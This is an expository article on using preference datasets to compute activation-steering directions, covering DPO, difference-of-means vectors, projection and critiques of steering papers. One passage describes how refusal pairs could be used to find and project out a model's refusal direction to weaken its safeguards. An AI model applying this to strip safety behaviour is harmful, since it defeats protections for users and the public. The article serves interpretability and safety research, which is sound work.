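# Preference datasets as a dual-use resource for locating and removing behaviours in language models

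## Preference pairs, activations and directions: the basic ideas

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Developers use these datasets late in training to shape how a model answers people, including how long its answers are, how readily it admits mistakes and which requests it declines. Since about 2023, researchers have also used pairs of texts to study models that have finished training. They run both texts in each pair through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and average the differences to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes often strengthens the behaviour that distinguishes the two sets of texts. Subtracting the direction, or removing the part of the activations that lies along it, often weakens that behaviour. Preference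 datasets already consist of suitable pairs, so anyone who publishes one to help train models also publishes material for finding, and perhaps removing, what the training put in.

### Preference pairs and how models learn from them

Take the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" One response is "About ten minutes, then cool it under cold water." The other opens by calling this a great question, remarks that cooks disagree about eggs, goes through altitude, egg size and starting temperature, and gives the ten minutes in its sixth sentence. A labeller who prefers the first response marks it as *chosen* and the second as *rejected*. The dataset then stores three texts, the prompt and the two responses, and usually no reason. Rambling is the obvious fault of the rejected response, but that response is also longer and more flattering, and the label fits those descriptions just as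 well. (Length and rambling are not quite the same thing. The rating guidelines of *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of rated responses, tie verbosity to what the prompt calls for, so two responses of equal length can get different ratings.)

The labellers may be ordinary users, experts or other models. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, so a single human label is a fairly noisy measurement, especially where the two answers are close. Experts can also write answers as well as choose between them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts,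 in which experts wrote the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs.

Large preference datasets are mostly built without human judges. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the roughly 260,000 pairs used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open language model. In 125,000 pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the output of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are conversations of several turns.

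Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps: developers first fit a separate reward model that predicts the labels, then train the language model to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and minimise a single loss on the pairs:

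$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began. The score $s(y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

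Before the first update, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both scores are zero and the loss on the egg pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the concise answer by 2 and lowers that of the rambling answer by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.47. The next update on this pair is also smaller, in proportion to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$ instead of 0.5, because DPO puts less weight on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it would fall just as far if both answers became less likely, provided the log-probability of the rambling answer fell by 5 more than that of the concise one.

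### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. An *activation* here means the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights.

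The individual numbers in an activation may not mean anything to a human reader. Directions, which are fixed combinations of all the numbers, are more promising. In the best-known example, from word vectors, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction led from female words to male ones. The general claim that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) expresses it by writing an activation as a constant offset plus many directions, each multiplied by the amount of its concept present in the text. To estimate that amount for a direction $u$ of length 1, one takes the dot product $u \cdot h$ with the activation $h$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

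In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version survives partly because it is such a limited claim. Success with one feature in one model does not guarantee success with the next feature or the next model. Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. Researchers who trained linear classifiers on a network that plays the board game Othello could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when they looked for "my stone" and "your stone" instead.

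"Linear" also covers several claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can detect the concept from the activations, moving activations along a direction changes the output, and activations are sums of such directions. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Representation Engineering* that a method that detects a concept well may fail to control it, so they put more trust in directions that pass tests of both detection and control.

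### Computing, adding and removing a direction

The usual way to find a direction starts with a *contrast set*, which is two groups of texts, one showing a behaviour and one not. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* lists one that would suit the egg example, with 994 pairs of concise and verbose answers that have the same meaning. The texts do not have to be paired. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the passages where a model backtracks in its reasoning with their whole collection of reasoning texts. Pairing helps, though, because whatever the two sides share, such as the prompt, largely drops out of the difference.

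With $a(x, y)$ for the activation on prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $N$ pairs of a response $y^+$ that shows the behaviour and a response $y^-$ that does not, the *difference-of-means direction* is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i, y_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i, y_i^-).$$

For example, suppose a model's activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and we have two preference pairs. The concise answers give the activations $(5, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, with mean $(4, 3)$. The rambling answers give $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -2)$, with mean $(1, -1)$. The difference between the means is $\delta = (4, 3) - (1, -1) = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the unit vector along it is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

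*Steering* means adding a multiple of $\delta$ to the activations while the model generates text: $h' = h + \alpha\delta$. If the activation is $h = (2, 1)$ when the model answers a new question, steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves it to $(5, 5)$, towards concise answers. A negative $\alpha$ moves it towards rambling ones. Researchers choose the size of $\alpha$ by trial and error, because too large a change spoils the text.

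Removal by projection deletes the part of the activation that lies along $\delta$ and leaves the rest unchanged: $h' = h - u(u \cdot h)$. For $h = (2, 1)$, the dot product $u \cdot h$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so $h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $u$ is zero. Projection shifts each activation by the amount needed to make its dot product with $u$ zero, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

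Projection moves both the concise mean and the rambling mean in the example to $(1.12, -0.84)$, which removes the average difference between the two groups. It does this by setting the component along $u$ to zero, but zero is not necessarily neutral between the two groups. The rambling mean started at $-0.2$ along $u$ and the concise mean at $4.8$, so in this toy model projection leaves activations close to the rambling side. There are also other candidates besides $\delta$ for the direction to remove. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart, also accounts for how activations vary within each group and will generally pick a different direction.

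### Where the method came from

Researchers were shifting networks' internal vectors to change their output before the work on chatbots. By 2016 they had steered image generators along a direction for smiling faces, and by 2022 others had extracted steering vectors from a language model, though they had to run an optimisation for each new vector. In 2023 researchers began to compute the vectors by subtraction alone, which takes less compute. In June Li and colleagues took the vector from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and shifted selected components of the model along it. A small model called Alpaca went from 32.5% to 65.1% truthful on a benchmark of common misconceptions. In August Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, cut the contrast set down to a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and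 "Hate", and named the technique Activation Addition. With a vector for weddings they got GPT-2-XL to mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, against about 2% without it. In October Zou and colleagues named the wider field representation engineering and presented both addition and projection as ways of controlling a model. They mostly used the main axis of variation among the pair differences instead of their plain average.

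A direction computed from one pair is unreliable, since two prompts differ in many accidental ways. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced a method that averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question followed by the letter of one of two answers, so the two sides differ in a single token. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the hallucinated answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On the same kind of test, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise, from 0.63 to 0.60.

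The approach spread quickly during 2024 to behaviours including the refusal of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 149 in 2024. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) find that the approach's success still depends heavily on the behaviour, the model and the layer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of a steering dataset as a list of triples: a prompt, a response without the behaviour and a response with it. A preference dataset is also a list of triples, with the rejected response in place of the one without the behaviour and the chosen response in place of the one with it. However, two free-text responses differ in far more than one letter, and nobody wrote them to isolate a behaviour.

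### What "dual-use" means here

Preference data is dual-use in the sense that one dataset can train a behaviour into a model, locate the direction along which the model represents it, and help remove it. The arithmetic is the same whether the behaviour is a fault or a safeguard. This meaning is more specific than the one in export control, where dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military applications.

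Suppose the chosen responses correct a user's mistake and the rejected ones flatter the user. A developer whose model flatters too much can train on the pairs, or compute $\delta$ and steer towards correction. In another dataset, the chosen responses might decline to help with a dangerous request and the rejected ones comply. A developer can use these pairs to build a safeguard, but someone else can compute $\delta$ from the same file and subtract it or project it out, hoping the model will comply. Anderson and colleagues write that steering in general can be used both to defend against attempts to get around a model's safeguards and to inject unwanted behaviour.

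Someone who holds a preference dataset can use the same pairs to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3 the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, although they found no pair in the data that shows the model caving in. Training only on the pairs from the large and the small Qwen model produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those pairs, without changing the texts, produced a rate of 0.6%.

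Developers can also inspect preference data before training on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal representations to list the concepts that separate preferred from dispreferred responses, so that people can decide which ones to let the model learn.

Methods that work on activations need access to the model's internals. The company that built the model has that access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. Someone who can only use a chat window cannot compute $\delta$ for that model or add it to the activations, even with the dataset.

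## Turning chosen and rejected responses into a direction

The formula for δ is a subtraction, and the whole computation takes under a minute on a small open model. Most of the work is in deciding what the formula doesn't specify, which includes which pairs to use, which token and layer to read, how much of the direction to add, and how to tell whether adding it worked. Two harmless behaviours, verbosity and correctness in mathematics, show why these choices matter.

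### Selecting pairs and running them through the model

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) built its verbosity direction from only 50 pairs per dataset. The model to be steered solved 50 mathematics questions with its usual written reasoning, and GPT-4o solved the same questions using as little English as possible. In one pair, which asks for the sum of three polynomials, the verbose solution takes 603 tokens and includes a double-check, while the concise one reaches the same answer in 251. Both sides are correct, so correctness should mostly drop out of δ, but authorship remains because a different model wrote each side.

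Someone who starts from a published preference dataset has less control and usually takes a random sample. Filtering the sample first can help. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, generated responses for and against 36 writing preferences. They then had a language model score each response from 0 to 100 for the relevant style, and dropped responses for a preference that scored below 50 and responses against it that scored above 50. Such filters address a problem that Hundia and colleagues ran into. They first used a model's ordinary answers as the side without the behaviour, but these answers often showed some of it or avoided the question. They got better vectors by asking the model for both extremes. According to Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, researchers often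 prefer multiple-choice pairs to free text because they are easier to make symmetrical and to score.

The next step is to run the model once on the prompt followed by the chosen response, and once on the same prompt followed by the rejected response. Both responses are already written, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Each pass produces an activation for every token at every layer.

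### Choosing a token and a layer

A response has many tokens, but computing δ requires one vector per response. Researchers usually average over the response's tokens, though some use only the last token, as Azizi and colleagues did, or the first. In tests by Hundia and colleagues, averaging generally worked better than using the last token. For example, they steered Gemma 2 9B towards preferring a small reward now over a larger one later. At the best layer, the steered model scored 1.00 out of 1 with the averaged direction and 0.69 with the last-token direction.

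The average should leave out the prompt's tokens. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) could no longer tell chosen and rejected activations apart once they averaged over the whole input. This is because the prompt's tokens have the same activations in both cases, so including them shrinks the difference between the two averages but keeps the variation from one prompt to the next. With a 300-token prompt and two 100-token responses, the difference shrinks to a quarter of its size.

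The direction also depends on whether each response or each token counts equally in the average. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools the tokens of all responses before averaging, so a response of 600 tokens weighs twelve times as much as one of 50. For a behaviour like verbosity, this would let the longest answers dominate the average on their side of the contrast.

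Researchers mostly look for the layer in the middle or later part of the model. Early layers deal largely with wording and syntax, and the last ones mostly with picking the next token. Testing every candidate is expensive: 22 layers at five strengths each meant 110 rounds of generation per behaviour for Hundia and colleagues. They found a shortcut in the *discriminability index*, a number that Braun and others had introduced. It requires only the dot product of each training activation with δ:

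$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average dot products on the two sides, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of those dot products. A high $d'$ means the two sides overlap little along δ. Hundia and colleagues steered only at the three layers with the highest $d'$ and kept the one that did best on validation prompts. The median gain was 100% of what the full search achieved with averaged responses, and 90% with last tokens.

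### Reading at the end of the prompt

Some methods use the activation at the last token of the prompt. A preference pair gives no contrast there, because both responses follow the same prompt and an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The two activations are identical, so δ is zero however many pairs one averages.

The prompts must differ to produce a contrast at this position. Hundia and colleagues kept the user's question fixed and put one of two standing instructions in front of it, such as always to prefer immediate rewards or always to prefer long-term benefits. The resulting direction describes what the model is about to do, whereas a direction from responses describes text that already exists. The two sides were very easy to tell apart, with the highest $d'$ ranging from 15.6 to 29.3 across the three models, compared with at most 6.9 for averaged responses. But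 choosing the single layer with the highest $d'$ worked slightly less well here, giving a median of 80% of the best possible gain instead of 89%. Every text on one side starts with the same instruction, which probably affects the model's activations in many ways that have little to do with steering. A preference dataset contains no such instructions, so anyone who wants to read activations at this position has to write them.

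### Averaging the differences, and why pairing helps

Suppose that the activation for pair $i$ has three parts:

$$a_i^{\pm} = \mu_{\pm} + g_i + e_i^{\pm}$$

The first, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, is the average for chosen or rejected responses. The second, $g_i$, is what the prompt contributes to both responses, such as the fact that they are about eggs. Everything else goes into $e_i^{\pm}$. Subtracting one side from the other gives

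$$a_i^+ - a_i^- = (\mu_+ - \mu_-) + (e_i^+ - e_i^-),$$

and $g_i$ has disappeared. The same point holds without assuming that the parts add up so neatly. Let $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ be the covariance matrices of chosen and rejected activations, which describe how much activations vary around their average in every direction. Let $\text{Cov}$ be the covariance between the two activations of a pair (strictly, its symmetric part, the average of that matrix and its transpose). Then

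$$\text{Var}(a^+ - a^-) = \Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- - 2\,\text{Cov}.$$

Since δ is the average of $N$ independent differences, its covariance is this matrix divided by $N$. If the chosen and rejected responses came from unrelated prompts, $\text{Cov}$ would be zero and only $\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-$ would contribute to the sampling error in δ.

For example, suppose that along some direction the prompts account for a variance of 9 and the individual responses for a variance of 1. Both $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are then 10 in that direction, and $\text{Cov}$ is 9. Without shared prompts, each difference has a variance of 20. With them, the variance is $20 - 18 = 2$. A hundred pairs therefore fix δ in this direction as precisely as a thousand unrelated responses on each side. (Pairing would do harm only if the two responses to a prompt tended to vary in opposite directions, which would make $\text{Cov}$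 negative.)

The benefit comes from giving both sides the same prompts. Keeping track of which chosen response goes with which rejected one has no effect on δ, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Shuffling the rejected column of a preference dataset would therefore give exactly the same δ. For the same reason, matching up unrelated texts afterwards doesn't reproduce the benefit. Hiramatsu and colleagues pair activations on medical research questions with the most similar activations from a set of general instructions, but they do this to study the individual differences.

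The subtraction does not remove variation between pairs or average differences between the two sides. A concise proof may differ from a rambling proof in other ways than a concise recipe differs from a rambling recipe. This variation stays in $e_i^{\pm}$ and averages out only as $N$ grows. Properties that differ between the sides on average, such as length, become part of δ and do not shrink as $N$ grows.

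### Setting the strength and checking on new prompts

The length of δ varies by layer and model, so the same α can make a small change in one layer or model and far too large a change in another. A common remedy is to rescale δ to the average length of the activations at its layer. If that length is 50, then α = 0.2 adds a vector of length 10.

Azizi and colleagues instead limit how much steering may change the model's next-token probabilities. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. For a direction of length 1 and a small strength γ, they show that

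$$\text{KL} \le \tfrac{1}{4}\gamma^2 a^2,$$

where $a$ is how fast the model's raw token scores move as γ grows. Allowing a divergence of 0.001 gives $\gamma = 2\sqrt{0.001}/a \approx 0.063/a$, which they reduce a little because the scores do not respond in a perfectly straight line. When they tried a range of strengths, this value fell close to the point where accuracy began to drop.

With this setting, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 1,543 tokens per problem on MATH500, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems, down from 3,984. Its accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 88.8% before. Much of that saving was possible without changing the activations. A prompt asking for very short reasoning steps reduced the same model's usage to 1,852 tokens, with 88.2% accuracy. The direction transferred between problem sets. The vector from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, had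 a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the one from MATH500 (1 would mean the same direction) and cut MATH500 solutions to 1,631 tokens.

Layer and strength should be chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another. Hundia and colleagues used 128 pairs to compute δ, 32 to choose the settings and 32 for the final test. They also rejected any setting at which four or more of the 32 responses were no longer fluent. This filter is necessary because a language model that scores responses for a behaviour may score gibberish highly. One steered response had broken down into repeating the same question, and still scored 3 on a scale from −5 to 5.

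A direction that does well on new prompts may still fail on a new kind of task. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions and then used them for summaries and emails, where many of the styles became much weaker. In both models they tested, bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to induce, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest.

In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) added two controls that would suit almost any experiment of this kind. They simulated 40 users who each asked a model to change its answers, then averaged the differences between first and revised replies to get one direction per user. On new topics, a judge with access to the user's profile preferred the steered answers. The first control reversed the direction's sign. The judge preferred the original steering to this, which shows that the gain did not come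 from just any disturbance to the model. The second control, a smaller check with five of the users, used directions taken from other users. These also did worse, but by much less, which suggests that a large part of each direction was a general improvement that most of the users would have liked.

### PALRS: correctness from 100 preference pairs

Correctness is harder to target than verbosity because right and wrong solutions can look much alike. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tried to target it with ordinary preference data in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*. Their method, PALRS, takes 100 random pairs from a public dataset of either mathematics or coding preferences.

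PALRS gives the model each response without its question, in the place of the user's message, and reads the activations at the formatting tokens that follow. Although these tokens end the prompt, their activations differ between chosen and rejected responses because the prompt is the response itself. PALRS computes δ at each of these tokens for layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, and picks the candidate with the largest dot product with the average chosen activation. It then rescales that candidate to the length of that average and steers the model with it at one layer.

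La Cava and Tagarelli expect this to work because chosen and rejected activations lie far apart but at a small angle to each other, from which they conclude that the differences between them mostly point the same way. That doesn't follow, because a small angle between two activations means only that the activations themselves point in similar directions. To learn whether the differences agree, one would have to compare them with one another.

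The results were nonetheless positive for all five models, on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered → steered | HumanEval, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

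The average relative gain was about 14% on mathematics and 22% on code. Scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning changed little, except in Llama 3.2 3B, which lost about 3% on average with the mathematics direction. A direction for one task sometimes lowered the score on the other. For example, the coding direction lowered the mathematics score of Llama 3.2 1B by about 10%.

These gains are probably overestimates. La Cava and Tagarelli tested on small selections from each benchmark. With 100 questions, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the gains in the table range from 2 to 10 points. For each model, they also report the result from the best random seed, token position, layer and strength in a grid search, and they describe no separate set of questions for choosing these settings. The best of many noisy results will usually beat the baseline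 even if steering does nothing, so the ten positive results are weaker evidence for steering than they appear to be.

PALRS also beat DPO trained on the same 100 pairs. Its scores were 2.6% to 20.5% higher on GSM8K and 2.6% to 23.1% higher on HumanEval, and it was about ten times faster (31 seconds against 300 for Llama 3.2 3B). But the DPO run was very short, with fewer than 40 updates (three passes over 100 pairs in batches of eight) at a low learning rate. The reported margins imply that Mistral scored about 0.44 on GSM8K after DPO, against 0.45 with no training, and that Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0.78 on HumanEval. The comparison shows that steering can get more out of 100 pairs than a very short DPO run does, but not how steering compares with DPO on a full dataset.

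La Cava and Tagarelli chose to add the direction rather than ablate it (project it out). They argue that chosen and rejected responses typically differ in only a few key tokens, so removing the direction would probably disrupt the model, but they did not test this. A simpler argument for the same choice is that projection removes the component along δ whatever its sign, so it would remove what marks a solution as right as well as what marks it as wrong.

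### How far apart chosen and rejected activations lie

Whether preference data yields a useful δ depends partly on how well the model already separates chosen from rejected responses. Galatolo and Beloucif measured this separation in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To make labelling large datasets cheaper, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) on up to 500 labelled pairs and used it to label the rest. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the chosen and rejected clusters mostly overlapped but had distinct centres. The centres coincided when they shuffled the labels, so the gap was not an artefact of the plotting. It could still have come from a difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, because shuffling would remove that gap too.

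Probe accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the model. On new pairs, probes picked the chosen response 75–80% of the time for Nectar, 60–63% for UltraFeedback and 58–62% for HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that the probes are near the limit on HH-RLHF, because human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. But the limit may be higher. If annotators make mistakes independently and each has the same chance of mislabelling any pair, 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time, and a perfect probe would match about 75% of their labels. The limit is 63% only if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others.

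Galatolo and Beloucif also report *Cohen's d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a value of 0.8 is large. Using all dimensions of the activations at once, they find values between 2.63 and 3.75, which they take as a sign of very substantial separation.

These values are hard to reconcile with the probes' accuracies. If chosen and rejected responses were normally distributed along some direction, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, a probe using that direction would correctly rank an independent chosen and rejected response with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d = 2.63$ that is 97%, and for $d = 3.75$ it is 99.6%. The probes' accuracies of 58–80% correspond to a $d$ between about 0.3 and 1.2, or less if the responses in a pair vary together. A probe trained on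 a few hundred pairs won't find the best direction, so the true separation may be somewhat larger, but this is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

A more likely explanation is the number of dimensions. The averages of two samples from the same distribution differ slightly by chance in each coordinate, and over a thousand coordinates these differences add up. Galatolo and Beloucif don't report their formula or sample size. One natural formula divides the distance between the two averages by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. With $p$ independent coordinates and $n$ responses per side, it gives about $\sqrt{2p/n}$ when there is no real difference. The smallest Qwen model in the study has 1,024 coordinates. With 250 responses per side, the number they used for another test, the formula would give $\sqrt{2048/250} \approx 2.9$, which is within the reported range. Real activations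 have correlated coordinates, so the exact figure would differ. Recomputing $d$ with shuffled labels would show how much of it is due to chance. The $d'$ of Hundia and colleagues has a similar weakness because they measure it on the same activations that produced δ, but this matters less when the aim is only to rank the layers of one model.

That other test compares the two whole distributions. It found a difference at roughly the 5% level or better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on UltraFeedback (p = 0.11). With 250 responses per side, the test would have been very unlikely to miss a real gap of more than two and a half standard deviations. Together, the results suggest a real but mostly modest difference, which is clearest in Nectar.

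A modest difference can be enough to compute δ, since the averages only need to differ and the responses don't need to form separate clusters. But it makes single responses hard to judge. The probes were 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate when classifying one response alone than when comparing two responses to the same prompt, which would be expected if much of the variation comes from the prompt and cancels in the comparison.

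The separation also depends on the version of the model. Using PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif found distinct centres in the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. The centres were much closer together in the version already trained on other preferences. The same pairs can therefore give a clear direction in one version of a model and a less distinct one in another.

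## How much of preference training a single direction reproduces

Running DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model can change all of its weights, while the direction δ, computed from the same pairs, has only about four thousand numbers. If steering along δ reproduced most of DPO's effect, anyone with the dataset could add that effect to a model or remove it without training. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of this kind in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO amounts to adding one vector to a model's activations.

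### The argument that DPO learns a vector

The argument starts from how a model picks its next token. Let $h$ be the activation after the last layer, once the model has read the context $x$. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $e_y$, and the model scores the token by the dot product $\langle h, e_y\rangle$. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\langle h, e_y\rangle}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\langle h, e_{y'}\rangle.$$

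Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle h, e_y\rangle - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares a preferred token $y^+$ with a dispreferred token $y^-$:

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h,\, e_+ - e_-\rangle.$$

For a pair of one-token responses, the DPO loss depends on $h$ only through this gap. Writing $c$ for the reference model's gap, which is fixed, the gradient is

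$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\langle h, e_+ - e_-\rangle - c)\big)\,(e_+ - e_-).$$

Everything before the last bracket is a single number, so for any prompt the loss falls fastest when $h$ moves in the direction $e_+ - e_-$. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes activations along a shared direction and leaves the rest of the model's internal organisation largely unchanged.

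Researchers tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, which they trained with DPO on OASST1 (conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked) and on Anthropic's HH data. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the trained model's, then averaged these shifts to get $v^\star$. The individual shifts were nearly parallel to $v^\star$, with most cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.96. When they subtracted $\lambda v^\star$ from the trained model's activations, its alignment and safety scores fell steadily as λ grew. At λ ≈ 1, the model behaved almost like the original.

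### What the argument leaves open

The identity holds for any model that computes probabilities this way, including one that has never seen a preference pair, so it is not evidence about DPO in particular. As Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer*, it is also exact only at the token where the two responses first differ. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, and after that point each response continues from its own context, with its own $h$ and $Z$. In the egg example from the first section, the first difference might be "About" against "What", as in "What a great question", and everything that makes the second answer rambling comes later.

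The vector $e_+ - e_-$ also changes from pair to pair. The next pair may diverge at "No" against "Yes", and the two differences need not point the same way. DPO updates the weights rather than $h$ itself, and the gradient at $h$ for one pair does not determine how the new weights will move activations on other prompts.

Raina and colleagues conclude that $v^\star$ equals $e_+ - e_-$, but they computed $v^\star$ by comparing two models on the same prompts. They did not compute δ, which differs from both quantities because it compares two responses within one model. At the position where the identity is exact, δ is zero because the two responses have not yet diverged. Parallel shifts between the two models therefore don't show that δ points in the same direction.

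The shifts are also less uniform than a cosine of 0.94 suggests. At that cosine, the component orthogonal to $v^\star$ is about a third as long as the shift ($\sqrt{1 - 0.94^2} \approx 0.34$). The subtraction experiment adds little independent evidence, because if every trained activation is roughly the original plus $v^\star$, subtracting $v^\star$ must roughly recover the original.

It would also be strange for DPO to learn a constant shift from the HH data, because the harmlessness pairs are supposed to teach the model to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. At the final layer, adding $v^\star$ changes the score of each token $y$ by about $\langle v^\star, e_y\rangle$ in every context. If it makes "Sorry" more likely when a user asks for an explosives recipe, it also does so when a user asks for an egg recipe. Using $\beta = 1$ may explain part of the result. A common value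 is 0.1, and a higher $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to its reference, where one vector is more likely to be a good approximation.

Raina and colleagues report no comparison with a control model, such as one trained on randomly swapped labels, so some of the common shift may come from fine-tuning itself. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on cosines. It compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Adding the average shift to the original model raised the rate at which it gave in to a cue in the prompt from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, while a random vector of similar length had no effect. One vector can thus reproduce a narrow behaviour very well. But a vector measured on generic prompts instead of multiple-choice questions raised the rate only to 0.28, even though its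 cosine with the first vector was about 0.7.

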